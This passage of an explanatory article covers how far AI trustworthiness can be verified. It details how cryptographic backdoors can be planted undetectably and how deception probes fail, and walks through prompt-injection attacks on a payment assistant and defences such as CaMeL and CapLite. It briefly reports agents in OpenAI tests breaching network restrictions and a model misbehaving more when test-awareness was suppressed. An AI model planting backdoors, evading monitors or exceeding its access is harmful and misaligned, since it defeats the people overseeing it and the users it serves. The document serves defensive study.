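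Theory suggests that transformers are especially hard to verify. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved that, for a simplified transformer that answers yes or no, finding out whether any input gets a yes can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the network. For the payment assistant, the equivalent question is whether any email could make it pay a stranger. But the hardest cases depend on inputs far longer than a real model could read, and the theorem is about the worst transformers, not typical ones. It rules out a fast method that works for every transformer, but a proof about a particular model may still be possible.

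### "Trustworthy" has no formal definition

Even faster verifiers would need a formal definition of the set S of safe outputs, and nobody knows how to write "behaves as the people relying on it need" as such a set.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives several reasons for this. People disagree about what an AI system should aim at. Even when they agree, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and nobody can foresee all the consequences of an action. What the system should aim at also changes over time, partly because using AI changes what people find acceptable. Großmann also discusses the proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, but someone would still have to say what makes a process fair.

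Security also makes this harder because a forged email sent from a supplier's hacked mailbox can look just like a genuine one. No rule based only on the email's text and the assistant's response can then distinguish the right payment from the wrong one.

People can still prove narrower properties, as Großmann accepts. For example, "No money goes to an unapproved account" is easy to write formally. But an ordinary payment gateway can enforce that rule, and proving that a gateway works is far easier than proving anything about a large network. If people can state a property precisely enough to prove it about a model, they can usually enforce it outside the model. The reason to rely on the model's judgement was that it could handle cases nobody had managed to put into rules, and a proof can't cover those cases because it needs a precisely stated property.

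### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a way to get proofs about much more than a payment rule. It requires a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in that world model. The verifier may produce a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

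The world model needs only as much detail as the task requires, and where the facts are uncertain, it should allow for more outcomes than can really happen. For the payment assistant, a model of the user's accounts and the bank's rules might be enough to prove that the balance never falls below a certain level. A system that gave medical advice would need a model of the human body.

Critics concentrate on that second kind of case. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world good enough to turn those proofs into strong guarantees about it. In an example from Großmann that fits this objection, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen appears that depends on a very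 similar interaction, and the same work becomes dangerous. Verification against a world model built before the pathogen appeared would have passed the work as safe.

Errors in the world model also weaken the guarantee. If the proof puts the chance of a violation at no more than one in a billion, but the world model has a one in a thousand chance of omitting something important, that chance can only be bounded at about one in a thousand overall.

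Großmann also doubts that proofs about individual systems would make society safe, because systems that are each aligned can still do harm together. This is a real limit on what such proofs can guarantee, but it is little reason to go without them.

Supporters can reply that AI is making verification much easier. Developers used an AI coding tool to build Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. Easier proofs would help wherever people already have a good specification and world model, but they wouldn't supply either one.

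### Backdoors that inspection can't find

An inspector with access to all of a model's weights may still be unable to find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to secretly sell customers a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. The paper proves that the company can do this without the bank being able to find out.

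The first method uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check. The company treats part of each loan application as a message and another part as a possible signature. It adds a signature check that overrides the model and approves the loan whenever the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. This assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

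This version is undetectable in the black-box sense, meaning an inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs won't find the backdoor. An inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature check, since it isn't hidden.

The second method is undetectable in the white-box sense, even to an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It uses a simple network with one layer of randomly chosen weights. For an input x, each unit i computes cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)), where gᵢ is a list of random numbers and bᵢ is a random shift. The sign of a weighted sum of the units decides the loan. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It picks them so that, for a secret vector s, every gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts each cosine by almost exactly half a cycle, which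 reverses the sign of every unit and therefore the decision.

The rigged numbers look like ordinary random ones. Telling them apart would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use problems of this kind to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If someone found an efficient way to solve them, the guarantee would no longer hold. The white-box version has another weakness, because anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s and then use the backdoor. The signature version doesn't leak its key this way.

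The white-box result also limits formal verification. Suppose an honest training method always produces networks that small changes to the input can't fool. A company could use the rigged numbers to produce a network that a small change can fool on every input, but that no efficient test can distinguish from an honest one. A sound verifier would never certify the rigged network. If the verifier runs efficiently, it must also nearly always fail to certify the honest network, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish them.

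Both methods are for classifiers, and the white-box one is for a much simpler network than a language model. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues wrote a cryptographic backdoor directly into a transformer's weights. An outsider who can only poison some of the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the secret enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the backdoor can't be cryptographically hidden. If the model could learn the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it the same way.

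Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the trigger was easy to learn, but the backdoor never worked when the trigger was designed to be cryptographically hard. The result assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, so it doesn't help an auditor who has never seen one and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

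### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may still be possible to disable a backdoor that nobody can detect, but more training won't always do it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a network whose weights don't change under gradient descent, the standard way of training.

They also analysed a defence that adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers. This removes the effect of any change small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can plan larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

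In a paper presented in 2025, Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan went further for some problems. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input. To find the answer for x, the defender picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. If both outputs are correct, the result is the correct answer for x. Each input the model receives looks random, so the attacker's carefully altered input never reaches it. Repeating this with different values of r corrects for occasional wrong answers.

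The method works regardless of what is inside the model, but only if the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure. Email tasks lack that structure, since there is no way to add a random email to an invoice and then subtract the answers. Another program could reword each email before the assistant reads it, which might disrupt a trigger that depends on exact wording, but no theorem guarantees this.

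### How a planted backdoor differs from an accidental flaw

These results don't show that ordinary flaws are undetectable. A planted backdoor is hard to find because somebody used cryptography to hide it, and flaws that arise by accident in training aren't hidden this way. A search may still miss an accidental flaw, but there is no proof that it must.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe other differences between accidental flaws and planted backdoors. Anyone who finds an accidental flaw can exploit it, while a backdoor can require a secret key. A better training method might remove accidental flaws, but a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to the result of any method. A backdoor can also work with a much smaller change to the input. If an input consists of a million numbers, exploiting an accidental flaw takes a change of size around 1,000, the square root of a million. A backdoor needs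 a change whose size is only a small power of a million, such as a million to the power 0.1, which is about 4.

So the threat depends mostly on who trained the model. A bank that downloads weights from a stranger can't rule out a backdoor by inspecting them, however good its tools. A developer that controls its own training, including the random numbers used in it, mainly has to worry about its own staff, poisoned data and accidents.

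### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to try to work out what it is computing. If this worked well enough, an auditor could look for an intention to deceive instead of waiting for the model to deceive someone.

The linear probe is a common tool. As the model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers h, and the probe computes a score w·h + b. Researchers label examples as honest or deceptive, then choose w and b so that the scores separate the two groups. This leaves the model unchanged. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, describes a version that fits a separate probe at each of six layers.

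Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as its AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. In 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that simple probes scored above 0.99 at predicting when their sleeper agents would misbehave. They warned that the high scores might be due to how they had planted the behaviour.

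A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by agents. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the runs in which an agent falsified something. At 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent. If an honest run lasts 50 turns and false alarms are independent, a 2 percent rate gives at least one false alarm in about 64 percent of honest runs (1 − 0.98^50), and the payment assistant's owner would soon stop reading the alerts. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the internal activity of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed their transcripts, so it detected signs of falsification in the text rather than in Gemini's internals.

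Probes can also fail badly in new settings. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) brings together several results on this. In a 2025 result, probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception they hadn't seen. In a 2026 result, however, the average AUROC across four models on unfamiliar subjects fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, even though that training wasn't designed to fool the probe. Below 0.5, a probe tends to rate honest statements as more deceptive than lies. Results varied a lot between models, so an auditor couldn't simply reverse the scores.

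*The Truth Was Never Gone* attributes the probes' failure to their training data. When the model always answers truthfully in that data, the true answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same. A probe may learn to detect either one, and the difference shows only when the model lies. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive answers scored 1.000 in a setting where the other probes scored close to zero, so the model still had the information, and the other probes had learned to detect the answer it was about to give. This is encouraging, but an auditor needs good examples of a model's lies to train the better probe, and a model with an unknown hidden aim may not have provided any.

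Interpretability can also help with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with this recognition while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This showed that the recognition had affected the results, which behaviour alone couldn't have revealed. It didn't show how the model would behave if all such recognition were gone.

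### Can interpretability ever be highly reliable?

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The following month, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. Current methods leave part of a network's computation unexplained, so a researcher who finds no deception can't rule it out in the unexplained part. Nanda still thought interpretability was worth having as one safeguard among several.

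Großmann is more pessimistic and argues that monitoring a model's outputs or internals can't reliably detect harm. The argument relies heavily on worst-case theorems, which don't show that monitoring fails on the models people actually use. The results from 2026 do show such failures for some probes, at least so far. A detector that misses four fifths of falsified runs when false alarms are limited to 1 percent is useful for choosing which transcripts to review, but not for certifying a model.

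Some researchers hope to get reliability by turning explanations into proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this approach, called compact proofs. A verifier program takes a model's weights and a researcher's explanation of how the model works, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but the bound is then weak. A good explanation lets the verifier skip most of the cases that a brute-force check would examine.

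*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried to prove how well one-layer transformers pick the largest number in a list. Better explanations of how the models worked led to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was the small, patternless errors that any explanation leaves out. In ordinary use these errors mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the same direction. Across many layers, the total could make the proven bound on performance useless. Language models have far more layers and perform far more complicated tasks.

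### What anyone can verify today

Simpler facts about a model are easy to verify. A developer can use a cryptographic hash function to compute a short fingerprint of the weights file, then sign that fingerprint. A customer who computes the same fingerprint and checks the signature knows that nobody has changed the weights since the developer signed them. Some processors can also sign a statement of which software they have loaded, so a customer who trusts the chip's maker can check remotely which model a server is running.

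A zero-knowledge proof can provide similar assurance mathematically. It lets a company prove that a particular output came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), a system called zkGPT produces such a proof for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. zkGPT doesn't yet handle long answers or prove how the model was trained.

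These methods protect against some kinds of tampering, such as a thief replacing the payment assistant's model with an altered copy. They don't show that the original model was trustworthy. If the developer signs a model that contains a backdoor, the signature will be valid and the backdoor will still work. Even a proof that the developer followed the agreed training procedure wouldn't rule out a backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers used in training, because the white-box method tampers only with those.

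### Who checks the checker?

Every method of checking a model relies on tools, which an attacker can target instead. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler altered to add a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Someone reading the compiler's source code would notice this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. He could then delete them from the source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but any compiler built from it with the altered compiler would still add the secret password to the login program.

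Thompson concluded that reading source code can't protect people from untrusted code if they didn't write the tools that process it. The same problem applies to neural network verifiers and to software that computes fingerprints or runs probes. These tools are part of the trusted computing base of any system whose security depends on their results.

Verifiers also produce accidental errors. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 answers from one early prototype that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, 94 from the tool that came fourth, and one from the winner. Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI coding tool, had none. But if developers use AI models to write the tools that check later models, models as well as people could carry out Thompson's attack.

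Comparing different tools is a partial remedy. David A. Wheeler showed in the 2000s that a second, unrelated compiler can expose an altered one. A clean compiler's source code should lead to the same program whichever of the two compilers someone starts with. The competition runs many verifiers on the same problems. If two results conflict, the verifier that reports a violation must supply an input that violates the property, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input.

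A claim that a property always holds is harder to check, because there is no single input to look at. The organisers therefore hope to eventually require a written proof for each such claim, which a separate program could check line by line. This also weakens Gumbau Mezquita's argument that only a general AI could supervise another one, since checking a finished proof takes much less ability than finding it. A person could read all of a checker a few thousand lines long, though it would still depend on the compiler that built it and the chip that ran it.

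## How does external enforcement work, and what does it guarantee?

External enforcement can block some harmful actions even if nobody knows whether the model is trustworthy. Suppose a user tells the payment assistant to pay this morning's invoice from Acme. Acme is owed $1,240, but a thief has sent a copy of the invoice with a different account number, and the model treats the copy as genuine. The model can't move money itself, because only a separate payment gateway holds the bank credentials. It sends the gateway a request to pay Acme $1,240 at the thief's account number.

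The gateway acts as a reference monitor, so it checks the request against a policy before anything happens. An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, gives an example policy for a purchasing agent. The agent may pay only vendors on an approved list, may never pay more than $50,000, and needs a person's approval for payments above $10,000. If the list also records each vendor's account number, the gateway refuses the request because the account number in it isn't Acme's. The gateway doesn't use the email or the model's reasons for proposing the payment.

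The table shows how the gateway would treat several bad requests.

| Requested payment | Result |
|---|---|
| $1,240 to the thief's account, under Acme's name | Refused: wrong account for Acme |
| $300 to an unknown supplier | Refused: payee not on the list |
| $1,200,000 to Acme | Refused: above the $50,000 limit |
| $18,000 to Acme | Held until a person approves it |
| $9,400 to Acme, which is owed $1,240 | Paid |
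| $1,240 to Acme for the second time | Paid |
| $2,000 to an approved supplier that has sold the user nothing | Paid |

The last three payments are wrong, but no rule forbids them. The policy controls where money can go and how much can go at once, and doesn't check whether the user owes the money. A hundred wrong payments of $10,000 each would cost $1 million. If the policy also capped payments made without a person's approval at $20,000 a day, the user could lose no more than that a day through such payments, whatever the model did. Money sent to a real supplier by mistake is also easier to recover than money sent to a thief.

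The same policy stops a thief who emails new bank details from the supplier's hacked mailbox, because the gateway uses its own record of the supplier's account, which the thief can't change that way. But it also refuses genuine changes of account until a person updates the record.

The gateway can apply these rules only because the request is structured. If the model could write "please settle up with Acme", another language model would probably have to interpret the sentence. O'Reilly's article recommends letting the model extract an amount from an email, but having ordinary code check that amount against the limit and the company's own records. A second model would be a poor choice for the check because the attacker's text could sway it too.

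### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the principles behind this design come from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One, least privilege, means each component gets only the permissions it needs for its task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. It doesn't need access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser.

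Permissions are easy to set for an assistant that only summarises invoices, since it never needs to pay anyone. But a general-purpose agent might summarise a file, run code and query a company database within an hour. O'Reilly's article therefore suggests granting permission separately for each action, with a credential that expires as soon as the action ends. Working out which permissions a task needs is still often difficult.

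Complete mediation means that every access goes through the check, which was also one of the 1972 panel's conditions for a reference monitor. Suppose the payment assistant can also use a web browser in which the user is logged in to the bank. It could then make a transfer on the bank's website without sending a request to the gateway, and the gateway's rules, however strict, would no longer protect the user's money.

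In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network restrictions and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this partly to incomplete mediation, because the restrictions covered direct connections but not an indirect route.

### How labels spread through a computation

The gateway checks the values in a request without knowing where the model got them. Information flow control keeps track of this by attaching a label to every value. A value computed from several others gets all of their labels. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use the labels U for untrusted and S for secret. If the payment assistant used them, part of its work might look like this:

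| Step | Value | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Take the payee from the user's request | Acme | None |
| Look up Acme's account in the approved list | Account ending 4417 | None |
| Read the email | Text of the invoice | U |
| Extract the amount from the email | $1,240 | U |
| Read the bank balance | $8,300 | S |
| Subtract the amount from the balance | $7,060 | U and S |

A policy can then use these labels, for example to block payments to any account number that carries U and to block sending outsiders anything that carries S. The assistant could pay the account in the approved list, but not one it found in an email. It also couldn't tell Acme that the user will have $7,060 left. Rounding that figure or copying it into a note wouldn't get around this, because the result would still carry S.

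Secrets can also leak through decisions. If a program sends the word "hello" only when the balance is above $1 million, the word itself isn't secret, but anyone who receives it and knows the rule learns that the balance is above that amount. A careful system therefore adds S to everything the program does as a result of checking the balance.

Labels are hard to track through a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries every label in its input. If an ordinary agent read one email and one bank balance, everything it wrote afterwards would carry both U and S, and a strict policy would block almost all of it. One solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions.

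### CaMeL

The best-known system that does this is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind researchers and others published in 2025. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which the programmer Simon Willison suggested using two models: a privileged one that can act but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text but can't act.

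Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. It does this before either model has read the email. For the Acme invoice, the program might be:

```
email = read_latest_email(sender="Acme")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and the amount", email)
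pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It fetches the email and gives it to the quarantined model, which returns an account number and an amount. Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to the thief. The quarantined model may attempt this, but it has no tools, and the program has no line that forwards email. The thief can affect only the account number and the amount.

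Willison's design alone wouldn't stop the thief from changing those two values. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their labels. If the policy accepts account numbers only from the user or the approved list, the interpreter will refuse to run the last line of the program. It would also refuse to pay a genuine invoice, since that account number comes from an email too. To pay anyone, the program would have to look up the account in the approved list.

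CaMeL is designed to prevent text in an email from adding steps to the program, and to block tool calls that use values whose labels break the policy. But the first protection depends on what the program does with the text. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on a task that asked the agent to precisely follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so the file's author could control the agent. Attacks on this task succeeded twice with CaMeL's policies switched off.

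*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) identifies other gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it doesn't protect someone who pastes an attacker's text into that request. It can also leak secrets through side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing. For example, if a program visits a website once for every $1,000 in the user's account, the number of visits reveals the approximate balance.

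CaMeL also checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. It has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their system translates the program into a finite set of states and searches every path through them for a violation. If it finds one, the privileged model can use it to repair the program. The search assumes a loop could stop after any number of rounds, so it may reject some safe programs.

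### How many tasks CaMeL completes

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. Tallam and Miller cite a 67 percent completion rate for CaMeL from an early version of its paper, a figure CaMeL's developers later revised upwards. Other researchers got worse results when they ran CaMeL themselves. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a new defence, also called SecureClaw. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Garby and colleagues tested it on only the banking tasks.

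| Source of the CaMeL run | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Comparison on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues | 0 of 588 | 37.5% | 67–71% with CaMeL's policies off |
| Xu and colleagues | 20 of 13,935 | 24.9% | 59.4% with no defence |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in all three sets of runs, but it completed only about half as many tasks as the alternatives. Garby and colleagues' comparison suggests that much of this loss comes from the policies rather than from splitting the work between two models. They tested only 16 banking tasks, so their estimate is imprecise.

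Some of the loss occurs because the privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's output before it has seen any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL therefore needs tool descriptions that state the exact format of the results, which AgentDojo's standard descriptions don't. People can add this information once for each set of tools. Small models also often wrote programs that didn't run. A better model would write better programs, but the same policy would still limit what they could do.

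Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97, the attack needed a tool call that no sensible program for the task would contain, so planning before reading was normally enough to stop it. For example, an attacker can't easily steal money through an agent whose program only summarises recent transactions. In the other 47, the program might contain a step the attacker could exploit, so the labels had to prevent the attack.

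### When the model writes its own rules

People wrote the policies that CaMeL enforced in these tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of systems that enforce rules outside the model, several of which reportedly stop nearly all attacks on AgentDojo. In some of these systems, the agent's own model writes the rules for each task. In Progent, for example, the model lists the tool calls it should be allowed to make.

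In November 2026, Xu and colleagues reported that small models do this badly. Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models tested, including 132 of 929 attacks on Qwen3-32B. The policies were also too strict elsewhere, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4 to 43.8 percent. With IPIGuard, in which the model plans a graph of tool calls, attacks got through on 13 models. With DRIFT, in which the model writes a planned sequence of calls and a checklist, attacks got through on 11.

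Larger models weren't clearly better at writing rules. In two model families, the larger models were more vulnerable to injection, and more attacks also succeeded against them under Progent. The largest model tested had 35 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models might do better. CaMeL was much safer on the same 15 models because its policies didn't depend on the model. When a model wrote a bad program, CaMeL usually failed to complete the task. Of the 20 attacks that succeeded against CaMeL, 17 were on a single model with 2.6 billion parameters.

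Xu and colleagues responded by building CapLite, which doesn't let the model write any rules. Fixed code sorts the tools into those that only read and those that change something, using verbs such as "get" and "send" in their names and descriptions. It also picks out the arguments that determine whom or what an action affects, such as recipients, amounts and web addresses.

In CapLite, the model first plans every action that changes something, seeing only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It then reads whatever it needs but can't add to the planned actions. Before each action, the code checks that every recipient, amount and similar argument appears exactly in the user's request, so a request that mentions $100 doesn't authorise a payment of $1. If a value is missing from the request, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

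This would stop the $9,400 overpayment that the gateway allowed. If the user's request gave Acme's account and the amount of $1,240, an email could not change either. But if the user wrote only "pay the Acme invoice", CapLite would have to ask the user about both, and the user might confirm the thief's account and amount.

None of the 13,935 attacks in the main test succeeded. The researchers also removed parts of CapLite to see which mattered. On eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded without the final check on arguments, and 53 succeeded when the model could add actions after reading the data. So both restrictions contribute to the result.

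Again, the defence roughly halved the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 59.4 percent for agents with no defence to 28.1 percent for CapLite. Under attack, CapLite completed 29.0 percent and undefended agents 50.2 percent. In about 43 percent of its failures on ordinary tasks, the model planned the wrong actions or left out ones it needed. Because the plan is fixed in advance, CapLite also can't go through a list of records and act on each one, or choose an action based on what it reads. Requests for confirmation, which the test counted as failures, accounted for only 8 to 12 percent. But CapLite used fewer tokens than even the undefended agents, and less than a fifth as many as CaMeL.

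CapLite doesn't stop an attacker from influencing dates, the text of messages or the agent's final answer to the user. AgentDojo includes 20 cases in which the attacker only wants a certain sentence in that answer, and Xu and colleagues left these out of the count because CapLite isn't designed to stop them. A thief might therefore get the assistant to tell its user that Acme has changed banks, just before CapLite asks the user to confirm the new account.

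### Proofs about the enforcement software

All these systems rely on software to track labels or compare arguments correctly. Garby and colleagues found several errors in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer text removed its untrusted label.

They also found a leak that involves code the program skips. Suppose a program marks the user as rich, then removes the mark if the user's balance is below $1 million. Otherwise, it skips the removal. CaMeL adds the secret label only when the program changes the mark, so a skipped removal leaves the mark public even though it reveals that the balance is at least $1 million. The program can then email an outsider whenever the mark is there.

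To rule out such errors, Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a programming language for agents, and proved that it has a security property called noninterference. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their secret inputs, the outputs an outsider can see have the same probabilities in both. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has checked every step. The main theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running, and it applies to the same software that calls the model. It does not cover what someone might learn from whether the program finishes.

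An agent written in LLMbda completed 75 percent of the ordinary banking tasks with GPT-5.2, far more than CaMeL with its policies on. This was partly because it used endorsement, which lets the model's program treat a particular untrusted value as trusted. The model must decide whether to endorse a value before the agent reads any outside data. Across three models, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

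Both successful attacks targeted a task in which the user asked the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The program had endorsed the file because it couldn't use the payment details otherwise. When the researchers disabled endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer complete the task. A user who asks the assistant to pay whatever an invoice says faces the same choice, and no method of tracking labels can distinguish a forged invoice from a real one.

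### Which leaks are the attacker's doing?

Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. If a user wants an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, the assistant violates noninterference by doing so, because its messages depend on private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a different standard, which compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted text.

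An agent leaks a pair of secrets, s₁ and s₂, if the attacker can send the same inputs in two runs, one with each secret, and observe something different. An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak every pair of secrets that the agent leaks, possibly in response to different inputs. An email that says "send your calendar" doesn't violate this standard, because the attacker could have got the calendar from the reference agent by asking for a meeting. An email that gets the assistant to include a password reset code violates it, because the reference agent would never send the code to anyone.

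Dongol's main positive result concerns a fence, a rule that withdraws certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the fence withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and never restores them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. But an agent that loses its email tool this way can't answer the email it has just read. The proof also assumes that each injected instruction produces a single tool call, and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.

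The fence can fail if the agent reads an email before withdrawing the tool for sending messages, because an injected instruction can make the agent use the tool in between. Withdrawing the tool just before the agent reads a new secret doesn't solve this, because the agent's memory may already contain other private information.

Approvals raise a similar problem. If a user approves one use of the email tool so the assistant can send a reply, an injected instruction could use that approval to send private data, and the monitor would then block the real reply. If the user approves the exact text instead, only that text can be sent. An attacker who can measure precisely when messages arrive may still learn a little, because an injected copy of the reply could arrive slightly early. For payments, this suggests asking the user to approve a specific payee and amount rather than "one payment".

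Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents. Ten were secure, nine leaked, and the security of the other six depended on conditions such as what the attacker could see. Some of the security proofs cover only one particular attack. An agent with labels like CaMeL's was secure against any behaviour by its quarantined model, but only because the monitor blocked every reply that contained private data, including replies the user wanted. A similar agent leaked when its plan used the quarantined model's answer to decide whether to send a 1 or a 0. Neither number carried a secret label, but the choice between them revealed the secret. Dongol didn't analyse CaMeL's stricter mode, which is designed to prevent this leak.

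Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them. People still had to check that the definitions meant what was intended. The definitions cover only leaks, so a relatively secure agent could still pay the thief's invoice. A monitor that refused every request would also count as secure.

### What a guarantee covers

If every payment passes through the payment gateway, and the gateway lets through only payments that the policy allows, then every payment that takes place is one the policy allows. This guarantee requires no assumption about the model, so it holds even if the model is mistaken, has a backdoor or is working for the thief.

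The first premise fails if there is another way to send money, such as the bank's website. The second fails if the gateway has a bug or someone has tampered with it or its list of accounts. The argument also doesn't show that the policy is good. In September 2025, researchers showed that a Salesforce agent could send customer data to a web domain on the company's approved list. The domain had expired, and the researchers had registered it for about $5. The enforcement worked as designed, because the policy allowed the transfer.

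More complicated guarantees depend on more assumptions. LLMbda's guarantee covers a fully compromised model only if the program contains no endorsements and developers have labelled each source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. Dongol's results apply only if outsiders can't write to any source the system treats as trusted, which rules out trusting a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers.

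A test without a successful attack supports a much narrower claim. None of the 13,935 attacks in CapLite's test succeeded, but they aren't independent, because they repeat the same 929 combinations of task and attack on 15 models and all use one style of injected message. If they were independent, the 3/n bound would put the success rate of such attacks below about one in 4,600. CapLite's design gives a stronger reason than the test to expect that no email can change a payment's recipient when the user has specified one, because the code checks the recipient against the user's request and ignores the email.

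A count of zero successful attacks can also be misleading. When Xu and colleagues tested DRIFT, no attacks succeeded on four of the models, but those models completed less than 10 percent of their tasks with DRIFT, so they rarely did anything an attacker could exploit. None of the 629 attack attempts in *SecureClaw* succeeded against CaMeL, yet Garby and colleagues found errors in CaMeL's interpreter by studying the code.

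Tests are still useful for checking the premises, because a successful attack might reveal a bug or a route around the monitor. Xu and colleagues also checked the records of 25,452 CapLite runs and found no action that broke its rules. If the payment gateway works as intended, every payment to the wrong account number will fail, however many invoices a thief sends the assistant. But an approved supplier could still add $8,000 to a bill and get paid.

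## Where does external enforcement fall short?

The payment assistant's owner needs a rule about unusual amounts to stop an approved supplier from adding $8,000 to a bill. The gateway could refuse any bill more than 20 percent above the supplier's previous one. That rule would catch the extra $8,000, but it would also refuse a genuine bill in a month when the user ordered twice as much. A dishonest supplier could also raise a $1,240 bill by 19 percent every month and be charging about $10,000 after a year without breaking the rule. The rule only approximates the judgement of the owner, who would recognise an unusual bill on sight.

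### Rules that resist formal statement

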